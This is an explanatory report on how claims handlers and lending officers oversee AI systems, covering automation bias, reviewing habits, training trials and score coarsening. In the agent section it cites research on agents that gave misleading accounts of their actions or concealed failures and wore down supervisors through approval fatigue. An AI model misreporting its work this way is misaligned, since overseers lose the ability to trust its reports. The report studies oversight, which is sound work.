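| Reviewers have fitting intentions | She cares more about her daily target than about errors |

Some of these assumptions are sometimes right. For example, the loan evaluators Wang and colleagues studied benefited from both the algorithm and the reasons it gave. But the EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants based on descriptions of patients, and they made significantly worse choices when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. Before relying on explanations, an insurer therefore needs to test them on its own claims handlers.

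The EDPS also proposes that where reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the firm should by default treat the system as if it were acting alone and design its oversight accordingly. This would be awkward for many insurers, because they could no longer count a handler's signature as a safeguard without looking at how the handler works.

### When an agent reads the file

A reviewer's job changes again when a language-model agent reads the documents and drafts the decision. An agent handling the householder's claim could open the plumber's report, look up the policy, wrongly conclude that the leak was gradual and write the refusal letter. The handler would see a summary, a reason and a letter that all agree, because the same misreading produced all three. Looking for contradictions, which helped the loan evaluators, would not help her unless she opened the report.

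Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents wear down the people who supervise them. An agent may produce plans, intermediate results and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and it repeatedly asks for permission to continue. After enough requests, people stop paying attention to what they are approving, which they call "approval fatigue". They also cite research in which agents gave misleading accounts of their actions or concealed failures, so even a reviewer who reads an agent's report carefully can be misled.

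The paper argues a position based on earlier research, including work on programmers who supervise coding agents, and has no data from insurers. Claims handlers may be in a worse position than those programmers, because a programmer can at least run the code to see whether it works, and a handler has no such test.

One response is to have the software check itself before a person sees the result. Roy and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, built such a system for insuring small and medium-sized businesses. One agent reads the application and drafts a recommendation. A second agent, which uses the same language model, challenges the draft by checking each stated fact against the documents and listing any problems. The first agent then revises its draft once. The system cannot issue a policy by itself. An underwriter sees the recommendation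 with links to the evidence, and accepts, changes or rejects it.

Roy and Singh tested the system on 500 cases for which experienced underwriters had agreed the right decision.

| Measure | Agent alone | Agent with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that matched the experts' decision | 92% | 96% |
| Cases with invented or unsupported claims | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Risky cases it would have wrongly accepted | 18 | 5 |

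In one example, a restaurant stated on its application that it served no alcohol, but the attached menu listed a full bar. Working alone, the agent missed this and recommended standard rates, but the critic caught the discrepancy by checking the original document. A similar critic could catch the error in the householder's claim the same way.

The experiment shows less about the human reviewers. Underwriters needed about two hours per case by hand and five to ten minutes to review the system's work. Roy and Singh planned to measure the override rate, but they do not report it. They do mention that reviewers easily corrected a few minor breaches of the underwriting rules. It is unclear whether reviewers would have noticed the remaining wrong recommendations, about one in 25, in an ordinary working week.

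Two agents running on the same model may also share blind spots. In one case, neither agent fully recognised that a daycare on the premises triggered a special rule. An underwriter who has seen 24 sound recommendations in a row, each already checked by a critic, has little reason to look for a missed rule in the next one. Roy and Singh acknowledge the danger of automation bias and recommend regular audits that compare how often underwriters accept recommendations with how often the recommendations are right.

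Their results come from selected cases rather than an insurer's everyday files, and they describe these results as an upper limit on what to expect in practice. The results also cannot show that the system is better than an underwriter, because the experts' decisions were the standard for a correct answer.

### The insurers' case for automation

Insurers have a good argument for automating much of this work, since most claims are valid, many are simple, and customers want the money quickly. A Cigna spokesperson told Healthcare Finance News that the company automatically pays the vast majority of claims that go through PxDx. The company also says that PxDx applies only after treatment, so a refusal leaves a patient or doctor with an unpaid bill but does not stop care. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, argues that everyone gains when insurers stop paying for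 unnecessary tests, because health care costs fall.

Automatic payment can also give handlers more time to review the claims that need it. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims a month and has 500 hours of handlers' time. If handlers look at every claim, they have three minutes for each. If software pays the 9,000 simplest claims, they have 30 minutes for each of the other 1,000, which is enough to read a long report and ring the plumber. The software will pay some claims that it shouldn't, but the insurer bears that cost directly, so it has a strong incentive to monitor these errors.

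The argument depends on the insurer using the saved time to review possible refusals. If it cuts the handlers' hours from 500 to 50, they are back to three minutes a claim, and every claim they see is one that the software did not approve. The insurer has a strong incentive to cut hours, because it saves money on staff and may also pay fewer claims. Few customers appeal, so they are only a weak check. Cigna expected only 5% to appeal after a PxDx refusal.

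Some American states now require a qualified professional to decide certain health insurance refusals, but this does not necessarily guarantee the 30 minutes for review. UnitedHealth similarly lets coordinators approve care but allows only doctors to refuse it. It is harder for outsiders to establish whether those doctors exercise their own judgement. UnitedHealth must hand over records of the doctors' pay and performance, which could help, but ArentFox Schiff note that these documents will not be public, so outsiders will depend on what comes out in court.

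## What do non-technical staff need to know, and how should they question an AI system?

Reviewers need to know their own field, a few facts about the system, and the procedure for disagreeing with it, but not how to build a model. Their task is to catch the few wrong outputs and accept the rest, and being suspicious of every output makes them worse at it.

### Three kinds of knowledge

Trade knowledge is what a good lending officer or claims handler had before firms introduced the software. The officer knows that a decorator's income often dips in January, and that two regular clients may be worth more than ten one-off jobs. The handler knows that the policy covers a joint that fails overnight but not one that drips for months, so she knows which word in the plumber's report the claim depends on.

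Staff first need to know what the system predicts. The decorator's 9% measures her risk of missing repayments, not her honesty or the prospects of her business. An officer who doesn't realise that her irregular income has already raised the score may count that income against her again when he reads her bank statements. He also needs to know which data the system used (her credit file and a year of transactions, but not her invoices) and where it has failed before.

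Staff need to know when to override the system, whom to tell and what to record. A claims handler who is sure that a refusal is wrong may still let it stand if she doesn't know whether she can approve a £4,200 payment herself. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment asked for this kind of guidance.

It also helps to know what sort of explanation to expect. The International Actuarial Association's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2025) sorts models into three groups:

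- Simple statistical formulas and small decision trees, where staff can follow the whole calculation.
- Gradient boosting and similar methods, where the firm can say which inputs matter most but cannot easily explain how the model reached one particular result.
- Language models and image recognition, where even the importance of each input is hard to establish.

The boundaries are loose, because a decision tree with thousands of branches is also hard to follow, but the grouping is useful in practice. For example, a claims tool built on a language model can write a fluent reason for refusing a claim, but the handler should not treat that reason as a record of how the tool reached its answer.

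An accuracy figure is also useful, though colleagues' habits may influence staff more. *Trust, Automation Bias and Aversion* (Gsenger and Strle, 2021), a review of research relevant to credit scoring, describes an experiment in which people earned $5 for each maze they solved within a minute and could buy an algorithm's help for $2. The researchers told one group that the algorithm was 75% accurate, told two others how many people used it, and told a fourth nothing. The usage figures persuaded people most. A new claims handler may likewise trust a tool because their colleagues do.

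Most staff don't need to know programming, statistics beyond percentages, or the names of modelling techniques. Only about 1.5% of the workforce needs specialist technical AI skills, according to *A Workforce Transformed* (2026), a report to the UK Treasury by the Financial Services Skills Commission, which represents financial firms on skills. The Chartered Body Alliance, a group of four UK professional bodies in insurance, banking and investment, similarly lists coding as a skill for some staff and a working knowledge of AI as a skill for most.

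Even writing good prompts may not deserve much study. Contributors to the Commission's report thought it was already declining as a separate skill, although an analysis by the consultancy EY in the same report lists it as a new skill.

### Habits for checking one case

Staff can apply this knowledge through seven habits. Five are for reviewing a single file, and two help other people find a fault. Some draw on experiments with loan evaluators, while others have less support and are closer to common sense. The example cases are invented unless the text says otherwise.

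The first habit is to form a view before looking at the system's output. Suppose a gardener applies to borrow £15,000 for a digger. Before opening the score, the loan officer reads the application and notes that she would lend £10,000 if the gardener's council contract is genuine. The score is 10%, mainly because of a large credit card balance. She had overlooked the balance, and the system had no record of the contract, so her reading and the score each add information. If she had seen the score first, she might have dismissed the contract as wishful thinking.

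This takes time, so it makes most sense for files where the decision is open. It could also make the officer stubborn about her first idea, so she should reread the file when she and the system disagree instead of defending her note. Employers can help through their choice of tool. Gsenger and Strle cite research suggesting that tools which gather and analyse information cause less automation bias than tools which recommend an action.

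Next, the underwriter should check the input data against the file. Suppose a home insurer's system suggests a premium of £610 for a house that cost £380 to insure last year. She finds that the form records a flat roof, but the photographs show a pitched roof with a small flat extension at the back. She can correct the error without knowing anything about the pricing model.

The International Actuarial Association has a checklist for the data that go into a model. It wrote the list mainly for people who develop or use whole systems, but most of it also works for a single loan application.

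| The data should be | What a lending officer can ask about one file |
|---|---|
| Current | Does the credit file still show a loan that the applicant has repaid? |
| Appropriate | Is this her own income, or the whole household's? |
| Consistent | Did one source give monthly figures and another annual ones? |
| Reliable | Who entered this: the customer, a broker or software reading a scan? |
| Complete | Are any months missing from the bank statements? |
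| Representative | She cannot tell from one file, so the model validator has to check |

The third habit is to ask what was missing from the system's data. The German adviser whose customer had taken a severance payment found out what was missing by talking to him. A useful general question is "What has changed in the last few months, or is about to change?", because a system that relies on past records will usually be slow to reflect a new job, a recovery from illness or the end of parental leave. According to Insurance Times, a roundtable held in September 2025 by the Chartered Insurance Institute (CII), the UK professional body for insurance, similarly concluded that firms must train staff to challenge recommendations that seem inconsistent with a customer's circumstances.

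Staff should ask questions that bring out facts the system does not already have. At the Chinese small-business lender, officers did worse on loans where they had asked for information the system had already used.

The fourth habit is to compare the system's stated reasons with the facts of the case, which helped the evaluators in *The Power of Disagreement* choose what to override. For example, a fraud system might flag a claim for a stolen car because "the policy began 12 days before the theft". The investigator sees that the customer has been with the insurer for six years and renewed the policy 12 days before the theft. The system has treated a renewal as a new policy, so its main reason for flagging the claim is wrong.

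A claims handler has to know whether the reasons on her screen are about the claim she is reviewing. A "local" explanation shows how each fact affected one result, while a "global" one shows which facts matter most to the model overall. If the screen lists the age of the policy as the most important factor for every claim, it is probably showing a global explanation, which cannot tell her why the system flagged this customer. Even a local explanation shows only which recorded facts changed the score, not whether those facts are true.

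The fifth habit is to check a generated summary against the source document. The Financial Services Skills Commission found that insurers already use language models to summarise claims and review medical reports. Suppose a doctor writes that a warehouse worker "could return to work if his employer can offer seated duties", and the tool's summary for his income protection claim reads "could return to work". Every word of the summary comes from the report, but the missing condition could decide whether the insurer pays.

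A handler with eight minutes cannot reread everything, so she can start from the policy, work out which fact the claim depends on, and find the sentence about that fact in the original. She should look hardest at dates, amounts, conditions and the word "not", where a small slip can reverse the meaning. To do this, she must know the policy wording well enough to tell which sentence matters.

### Habits that help others find the fault

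The sixth habit is to notice repeated errors and report them. A week after the stolen car case, the same investigator sees that the software has treated another long-standing customer's renewal as a new policy. Two files are enough to justify a report, because she can see what went wrong and the same error would affect anyone who had just renewed. The possible bias against parents on leave, by contrast, was visible only in the totals.

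Her report should include the two claim numbers, the error and what the files have in common. It should go to someone who can search for other cases and get the software corrected. She should also hear what happened, because she will probably stop reporting if nobody replies.

The last habit is to write down a specific reason for each override. A note such as "System counted renewal as a new policy; customer since 2020, see page 2" takes little longer to write than "Manager's discretion", but a colleague can check it. Over time, such notes also show which kinds of override turn out to be right.

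Sterz and colleagues warned that staff may stop overriding an AI system if they have to write a report each time. Gsenger and Strle mention police officers who followed the patrol routes recommended by software to avoid having to justify a departure. To reduce this effect, an insurer could ask staff for a one-line explanation of every override and of a random sample of the recommendations they accept.

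*AI Workforce Transformation*, an article about banks by the consultancy Deloitte, also recommends documenting overrides. It treats a falling override rate combined with sparse or formulaic notes as a warning sign of automation bias.

### Why general distrust fails

Telling staff to be sceptical of everything the system produces can backfire, as some simple arithmetic with illustrative figures shows.

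Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong. Let *h* be the share of those wrong outputs that a reviewer overrides, and *f* the share of right outputs that she overrides. If each case has only two possible answers, such as approve or refuse, her overrides improve accuracy only if

*h* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

The left side is the share of all cases that she corrects, and the right side is the share that she spoils.

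Suppose a system decides 1,000 loan applications and gets 80 wrong and 920 right, so *e* is 8%. A distrustful reviewer overrides half of the wrong decisions (*h* = 50%) and only one in twenty of the right ones (*f* = 5%). She corrects 40 decisions but spoils 46, so the bank ends up with six fewer right decisions than if no one had reviewed them.

A selective reviewer overrides 30 wrong outputs and 10 right ones. She catches fewer mistakes, but the bank gains 20 right decisions.

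The distrustful reviewer made 46 more overrides than her colleague, which corrected 10 wrong decisions and overturned 36 right ones. General distrust usually causes this problem because it raises both *h* and *f*, and far more of the system's outputs are right than wrong.

The more accurate an AI system is, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve its decisions. If the system has a 20% error rate and a reviewer corrects half its mistakes, she can wrongly overturn up to 12.5% of its correct decisions before she increases the total number of errors. That limit falls to about 4.3% with an error rate of 8%, and about 1% with an error rate of 2%.

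Gsenger and Strle describe two terms from research on trust in automation. "Calibration" is how well people's trust matches what a system can do, and "resolution" is how finely their trust varies with its ability. A reviewer told to be sceptical of everything has low resolution, because she treats the system's best work like its worst. To tell them apart, she needs specific information, such as that the summary tool is reliable on typed reports but poor on handwritten ones.

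### When one mistake costs more than the other

So far, every mistake has counted the same. In lending, a wrongful approval usually costs the bank more than a wrongful rejection. Suppose a wrongful approval costs it £3,000 in unpaid debt, and a wrongful rejection costs £500 in lost profit.

The direction of an override now matters. If an officer turns an approval into a refusal, the bank saves £3,000 when she is right and loses £500 when she is wrong, so it gains overall if more than one in seven of these overrides is right. If she turns a refusal into an approval, the bank gains £500 when she is right and loses £3,000 when she is wrong, so more than six in seven have to be right.

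The table applies these costs to the two reviewers, on the assumption that the system's 80 errors are 40 wrongful approvals and 40 wrongful rejections, and that each reviewer overrides only approvals or only rejections.

| | Distrustful reviewer | Selective reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden | 40 | 30 |
| Right outputs overridden | 46 | 10 |
| Change in right decisions | −6 | +20 |
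| Change in profit if she turns approvals into refusals | +£97,000 | +£85,000 |
| Change in profit if she turns refusals into approvals | −£118,000 | −£15,000 |

The distrustful reviewer makes the bank's decisions less accurate, but if she only turns approvals into refusals, she earns the bank more money than her colleague does. The selective reviewer loses the bank money if she only approves applicants the system refused, even though three-quarters of her overrides are right. A bank that looked only at profit would therefore encourage its officers to refuse applicants.

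These are only the bank's costs. A wrongly refused decorator may have to borrow from a more expensive lender or go without her van, and a borrower who should have been refused may lose his savings trying to repay the loan. Counting harm to customers could shift the balance either way.

In insurance claims, the firm's own costs are an even worse guide. If the insurer wrongly refuses the householder's £4,200 claim and he never complains, the mistake looks like a saving in its accounts. A handler can't be expected to decide on each file how much weight the customer's loss deserves. Senior managers should decide that and write it into the procedure, for example by requiring stronger evidence for a refusal than for a payment.

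A firm also has to estimate *e*, *h* and *f* to use the formula. It can't get them from the override rate, because that rate combines good and bad overrides. It needs a sample of cases where it has independently established the right answer, and for refused loans that answer may never be certain.

### What the professional bodies ask for

Signatories to HM Treasury's *Financial Services Skills Compact* (2026), launched in July, commit to training all their UK staff in AI and other critical skills over a rolling three-year period. This gives them some reason to decide what their staff should learn, and several professional bodies have published lists of skills that could guide them.

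| | Chartered Insurance Institute | Financial Services Skills Commission | Actuarial bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trade | Principles of insurance for front-line staff, with more depth in senior roles | Skills specific to finance, such as underwriting and accounting | The right knowledge and skill for each piece of work |
| The system | AI literacy as a fundamental skill, alongside numeracy | How AI works, its risks and its limitations | Enough understanding of a model to identify material risks |
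| Procedure | A person in the loop who is active, informed and accountable | Handling exceptions; risk and compliance skills | Agreeing who is responsible, consulting other experts, speaking up |
| Attitude | Professional scepticism and confidence to question outputs | Critical thinking, judgement and adaptability | "Constructive scepticism" |

All the lists include a questioning attitude, but they give the least guidance on procedure. A claims handler could meet every description in the table and still not know whether she may pay the householder without asking anyone. The Chartered Body Alliance rightly leaves part of the procedure to employers, who must define where, when and how staff use each technology and who is authorised to use it.

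The Chartered Insurance Institute's view of front-line staff seems to have changed. Its *Data and Technology (Insurance)* (2023) sets standards for four bands of seniority and places front-line staff in the lowest, where they "gather and use information" and should be able to use the technology their role requires. People who "critically question information" appear only in the third band, with middle managers and senior technical staff. Under that scheme, the person best placed to open the plumber's report is two bands below the people whose job is to question it.

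By August 2026 the institute was calling for customer-facing staff, as well as boards and risk teams, to have practical training in scepticism and questioning automated outputs. Walker (2026) reports in *CCI Issues Warning on AI Fluency Gap* that the institute warned that a human in the loop is not a safeguard in itself. An insurer that still trains its handlers to the 2023 standards would miss this change. According to Insurance Times, the institute has promised benchmarks and "live playbooks", which could supply some of the missing procedure.

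The actuaries' guidance is the most specific. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *Ethical and professional guidance on Data Science and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that actuaries are unlikely to be experts in every part of an AI project, but says they should understand the model well enough to identify material risks and get help from other professionals with the rest. They should also speak up if they believe a use of AI is unethical or unlawful. The guide is voluntary, but it explains how to apply a professional code that members must follow. Australian actuaries have similar guidance, and the Actuaries Institute's *Professionalism Training* confirms that their code covers overseeing AI tools as well as designing and using them.

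This standard would suit many other reviewers. A claims handler who cannot repair the model could still learn to recognise a material risk, know whom to ask and be free to speak up.

The International Actuarial Association is less helpful about such people. It sets out what to teach executives, senior managers, data scientists, IT teams, and legal and compliance staff. It also has a general category for all employees, who learn the basics of AI, ethics, data security and how to report concerns. It says that teams responsible for using AI need appropriate training, but it has no separate category for a handler who reviews 60 recommendations a day, so she could easily receive only the general training.

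Agreement between the lists is weaker evidence than it looks, because the organisations draw on each other's work. The Chartered Insurance Institute drew on the Commission's skills framework and more than 160 interviews to develop its own framework. The institute also belongs to the Chartered Body Alliance, which submitted evidence for the Commission's latest research. That research used roundtables and interviews with people from 113 organisations, so it is a good record of what the industry believes it needs, but it did not test whether people with these skills catch more errors.

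### Does trade knowledge matter more than AI literacy?

The Chartered Insurance Institute warned of a gap in AI "fluency", but others think firms should worry more about losing knowledge of the trade. Intuition's *AI fluency is not the same as banking fluency* argues that people may come to rely on AI for banking expertise they don't have, and so be unable to question it. They need to understand balance sheets, credit risk, regulation and the wider effects of a decision. Intuition sells banking courses, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

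Deloitte similarly argues that the best supervisors of an automated process are often people who understand the manual work it replaced. Its example is plausible but invented, so it is not evidence for the argument. In the example, a bank installs an AI system to detect money laundering and cuts its experienced investigators. When the system flags a complex case with low confidence, the remaining junior analysts close it, and the bank fails to report suspicious activity.

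The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest. Intuition and the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, want staff to have both kinds of knowledge. A firm with a limited training budget still has to decide which to teach first, and cases from lending and claims offer some guidance.

Trade knowledge is most useful for recognising a wrong answer. Understanding how the software worked would not have helped the German adviser realise that his customer could live on a severance payment until his pension began.

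But experience alone does not protect people from either failing. Gsenger and Strle note that experts as well as novices become complacent about automated systems. Despite their experience, the officers at the Chinese lender did worst with borrowers who had other loans. If they had known and believed that the system was good at weighing complicated debts, they might have left those recommendations alone.

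Trade knowledge mostly raises *h* in the formula, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer catches, while knowledge of the system mostly lowers *f*, the share of right outputs that she spoils. The two effects overlap, since a handler who knows that a tool misreads handwriting will also catch more mistakes, and an experienced underwriter may recognise that an odd-looking price is sound. The distinction still explains how a veteran can catch many wrong outputs and yet make the overall results worse by spoiling too many right ones.

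An insurer could test this directly and fairly easily. It could give the same files, some with known errors, to experienced and new handlers, and give half of each group a one-page account of what the tool predicts, which data it uses and where it has failed. By counting the decisions handlers corrected separately from those they made worse, the insurer could see how much experience and knowledge of the tool each help. Until firms do this, the case for putting either one first rests mainly on opinion.

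One practical reason to choose reviewers for their trade knowledge and then teach them about the system is that learning to judge a loan or a claim takes years of handling ordinary cases, while a page of facts about a tool takes minutes to read. The firm also has to rewrite that page whenever the tool changes.

That experience may become scarce. The Financial Services Skills Commission estimates that by 2035 the UK sector could lose up to 450,000 of its 780,000 highly skilled workers through turnover and retirement. It also reports concern that automating junior tasks will leave new staff without a way to learn the trade. The Commission expects basic research skills, including digesting and summarising sources, to decline, yet a handler needs these skills to check an AI summary.

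## What training has been tried, and does it work?

Insurers and professional bodies offer plenty of AI training, but they have published almost no evidence that it helps staff catch a system's mistakes. Researchers have tested several methods, mostly outside finance, and on balance their results favour showing people where a particular system fails over teaching them about AI in general. In lending, showing a simpler score on the screen also improved decisions.

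### What two insurers teach their staff

In 2025 the European Commission's AI Office asked firms in its voluntary AI Pact how they were meeting the AI Act's duty on AI literacy. The April version of its *Living Repository of AI Literacy Practices* (2025) contains 28 replies, two from insurers and none from a bank. The firms describe their own programmes, and the office warns that copying one does not guarantee compliance. The office relaunched the collection that November with more than 40 examples, according to the European Commission's *Revamped repository of AI literacy practices* (2025).

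Generali, a large Italian insurer, has run its AI training programme since 2019. All employees can take basic courses on what AI is and how the company uses it. Those who work with an AI system, such as claims handlers, can take intermediate courses on how it works and how to use it responsibly, and developers get advanced classes. Staff must pass an assessment before they move up a level. Generali also runs internal schools with universities, which retrain some employees as data scientists and teach new AI skills to actuaries and accountants.

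Generali reports that about 40% of participants saw their role develop after training, and that their new skills helped launch more than 18 new services. It also says the programme built trust in AI, which sped up its adoption. Trust and adoption are reasonable aims for a business, but a claims handler who trusts an AI summary tool more may open fewer of the plumbers' reports it summarises. Recamara reports in *Generali launches Excellence Academy as insurer bets on people* that the company has since replaced its learning function with an academy for its roughly 90,000 employees.

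Gjensidige, a Norwegian insurer, requires all employees to take an online course and then trains them by role. Analysts learn about model risk and data. Claims staff learn about the systems they use and what can go wrong with them. Colleagues provide the training on systems that Gjensidige built, while training on bought systems relies mainly on the supplier's materials. Staff can also look up each system's intended purpose in a register. For those who want more training, Gjensidige helped to develop a university course on AI in finance worth 7.5 European credits, or about 200 hours of study.

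This training is closer to what a reviewer needs because it covers the tool she uses. It is probably weakest for systems bought from suppliers, who have little reason to dwell on their products' failures. In April 2025 Gjensidige said it was too early to measure the effect. It was tracking how many people took and finished the training, which would not show whether a handler could spot a misread report.

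Firms have had little legal pressure to find out whether their training works. Chambers reports that, even before the Omnibus softened the AI literacy duty, the Commission thought firms did not have to measure what their employees know about AI.

### Courses from professional bodies

Most courses for individuals teach them to understand or use AI. For example, the CII offers *Introduction to Data Science & AI for Insurance*, a masterclass on business uses, and a shorter workshop. The Chartered Banker Institute's *Digital & AI Evolution in Banking* (2024) is open to bank employees at every level.

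Two other courses spend more time on what can go wrong. One is the certificate in ethical AI from the Chartered Institute for Securities & Investment (CISI), whose contents appear in FINSIA's *Certificate in Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, the version for Australian members. The other is the CFP Board's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Insurance Ethics* (2024), an American course.

| Course | Length | Content |
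|---|---|---|
| CII introduction | Up to 30 hours | Data science and AI in insurance |
| CII masterclass | One day | The AI market, strategy, and tools for planning where to use AI |
| CII workshop | Three hours | How AI works and what insurers use it for |
| Chartered Banker certificate | 5 credits, or about 50 hours | Digital, AI and automated banking |
| CISI certificate | Five modules and two further hours | Ethics, professional codes, risk management and strategy |
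| CFP Board course | 2.5 hours | Discrimination, privacy, claims handling, and the risks of relying on AI when advising clients |

Passing these courses is limited evidence that someone can oversee AI well. The Chartered Banker certificate ends with a one-hour multiple-choice exam with a pass mark of 60%. A banker could pass such an exam by knowing what automation bias is and still accept a wrong AI summary at work. The CII's longer course requires an assignment of about 1,500 words, worth 80% of the marks, and contributions to an online forum. The ethics courses come closer to teaching people to challenge AI, but someone who knows that a system may discriminate may still miss a bad recommendation in a particular file. Insurance Times reports that the CII itself now wants training to go beyond basic tool use.

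### How many staff have had no training?

Articles on this subject often state that 55% of financial services employees have never had official training in AI tools. An opinion piece on Finextra, for example, repeats the figure without naming the survey it comes from.

The figure comes from a survey by Smarsh, a company that helps financial firms capture and monitor their communications. The survey covered 2,000 UK employees in financial services and insurance, according to FF News' *New Smarsh UK Survey Shows AI Adoption Surges in Financial Services*. It asked about tools that employees use for their own work, and HRreview's *UK financial services employees call for AI transparency and safeguards* gives ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot as examples. The 55% could therefore include a claims handler whose employer had trained her on its claims system, and the other 45% could include one who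 had only been shown how to write a prompt.

Smarsh also has a commercial interest in the subject. Nearly 70% of respondents said they would feel more confident if their employer monitored and recorded the tools' output, which is close to what Smarsh sells.

Employers are more positive. *UK Finance Chiefs Bet Big on AI* (Quinn) reports that only 11% of 157 UK financial services leaders said their firm had no formal AI training, and 46% said it was investing heavily. That survey was for Multiverse, which sells training. Both surveys could be right, because a firm can have a training programme that most of its staff never attend. But neither measures how many reviewers have learned to question the systems they review.

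### Trials of training

*Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) tested whether people check software's advice more carefully if they have seen it fail during training. Twenty-four people ran a simulated life-support system with the help of software that diagnosed faults. In training, some of them saw the software give wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that it could be wrong. The researchers then measured how much of the relevant information each person looked at before accepting a diagnosis. Those who had seen the software fail checked more, but still not everything they should have.

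An insurer could copy this by having new handlers process practice claims in which the summary tool makes real mistakes, then telling them which mistakes they missed. The experiment was small and did not involve insurance, but claims handlers face the same temptation to skip checks.

There is less evidence that general lessons about AI work. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, three of the six suggestions contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who saw only suggestions without deliberate errors.

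Every doctor in the trial had taken the training, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Untrained doctors might have done even worse. The trial does show that highly educated professionals can remain open to automation bias after 20 hours of teaching, which is far more than most courses for insurance staff provide. An insurer should not assume that a half-day workshop will do better.

Training people on the specific model they will use looks more promising. In *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance on Machine Learning Models* (2022), Chiang and Yin gave members of the public different tutorials before they made decisions with a model's help. An interactive tutorial on the model itself helped people who were already good at the task to stop following the model where they could do better. People who were bad at the task relied on the model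 as much as before. This supports choosing reviewers who are already good at the task.

Cabrera, Perer and Hong tried something simpler in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023). Their 225 participants looked for fake reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds, and some read short descriptions of the kinds of cases the AI handled well or badly. The descriptions could make people's decisions more accurate by helping them notice more of the AI's failures and rely on it more where it was good. A bank might similarly tell staff that the score is reliable for salaried applicants but often too harsh on people returning from parental leave.

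Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, are more pessimistic about training. They briefly review older research, most of it not about AI, and conclude that teaching people to avoid errors of judgement usually fails unless the teaching is very extensive, such as a course in statistics. Even then, what people learn in one field often doesn't carry over to another. They were arguing for an alternative to training, so they had reason to stress its failures, and they acknowledge that some researchers have designed exercises that reduce a specific bias. Their conclusion still fits the trials above, in which the narrower lessons did better.

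None of the trials involved lending officers or claims handlers, and none retested participants months later. Most participants had more time and fewer distractions than a claims handler with 60 files to clear. A firm could sensibly borrow practice on real failures, prompt feedback and a specific explanation of the tool, but it would have to test for itself whether the effects last.

### Changing what the reviewer sees

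A firm can also change what its staff see on screen instead of training them. Dreyfuss and Hoong studied "coarsening", which means replacing a detailed score with a few broad groups. The traffic light in the German banks is one example. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy American mortgages from lenders, also use software that sorts applications into groups such as "approve" and "refer". Lenders often choose the boundaries between groups by rule of thumb. "Calibrated" coarsening means working out where those boundaries should go.

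Hiding information from reviewers could help because many of them trust their own reading of a file too much, even when the AI's score already reflects everything in the file. A reviewer who gave each piece of evidence its proper weight would do best with the full score.

A lending officer might average her own estimate with the AI's score and approve a loan if the result is above 50%. If she thinks an applicant has a 40% chance of repaying and the AI estimates 55%, the average is 47.5%, so she refuses. But if the AI has used everything she has seen, its score is the better guide and she should have approved the loan.

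Now suppose her screen shows only "above 50%". She knows that scores above 50% average 75%, so she treats this one as 75%. Her average rises to 57.5%, and she approves. The message made a weak recommendation look stronger by grouping it with strong ones.

The same grouping can do harm. Suppose she puts another applicant's chance at 20% and the AI says 90%. If she sees the full score, her average is 55% and she rightly approves. With only the message, her average is 47.5% and she refuses. Grouping therefore helps only if cases like the first outnumber cases like this one.

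The theory puts the boundary at the point where someone relying on the AI alone would switch from refusing to approving. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the boundary is a 50% chance of repayment. If a wrongful approval costs the bank six times as much as a wrongful rejection, as in the earlier example of £3,000 and £500, the boundary rises to six in seven, or about 86%. A bank with those costs that set its boundary at 50% would steer officers towards many loans that lose it money.

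### The experiment with loan specialists

Dreyfuss and Hoong recruited American loan officers, underwriters and loan processors in October 2024, and 149 completed the experiment. The participants had 12 years' experience on average. Each judged 60 simplified versions of real applications from Home Credit, an international lender whose records showed who had repaid on time. They earned 10 cents for each correct decision.

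Participants first made ten practice decisions without AI. They then made ten decisions in each of five conditions, in random order. In one condition they had no AI, and in another they saw the AI's full score, an estimate from 0 to 100 of the chance of repayment. In the other three they learned only whether the score was above or below 30, 50 or 70. Because both kinds of mistake carried the same penalty, the theory predicted that a threshold of 50 would work best.

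| What the specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The full score | 70% |
| Above or below 30 | 69% |
| Above or below 50 | 74% |
| Above or below 70 | 67% |

As predicted, participants did better with the boundary at 50 than in any other condition, while those given the full score did not do significantly better than those with no AI. Participants with the boundary at 50 also took about 43 seconds per application, roughly three seconds less than with the full score. Most of the gain came from approving good applicants they would otherwise have refused, especially when they were unsure after reading the application themselves.

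Approving everybody would have been correct 66% of the time, so the specialists' experience added very little when they worked alone. Following the AI every time would have been correct 82% of the time, better than the specialists did in any condition. They had no information that the AI lacked, so when they departed from its advice they mostly replaced good decisions with bad ones. The simpler message helped by getting them to do this less often.

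Dreyfuss and Hoong therefore found a remedy for algorithm aversion in a setting where the reviewers had nothing to add, not a way to help people catch an AI's mistakes. A German adviser who knows about a customer's severance payment does have something to add, and the simpler message, "below 50%", could even hinder her. She couldn't tell from it whether the full score was 48%, in which case the payment might well justify the loan, or 5%, which would suggest that something else is wrong.

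The specialists in the experiment had received a briefing on the AI's data and accuracy, heard how well they had done in practice, and learned that the AI used every detail they could see. They could reread this at any time. They still gave their own judgement too much weight, which suggests that facts about a system don't always change how people use it.

The gains varied between people. With the boundary at 50, men were 9.5 percentage points more accurate than when working alone, and women were 2.6 points more accurate. The two groups were about equally accurate without AI, so Dreyfuss and Hoong think the men were more willing to follow it. Less experienced specialists did worse alone and gained more from AI. The researchers used a statistical model of each specialist's past decisions to predict that choosing a boundary for each person would add another 2.5 points. A bank would need to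 be careful, because giving men and women different information for the same job could cause legal trouble.

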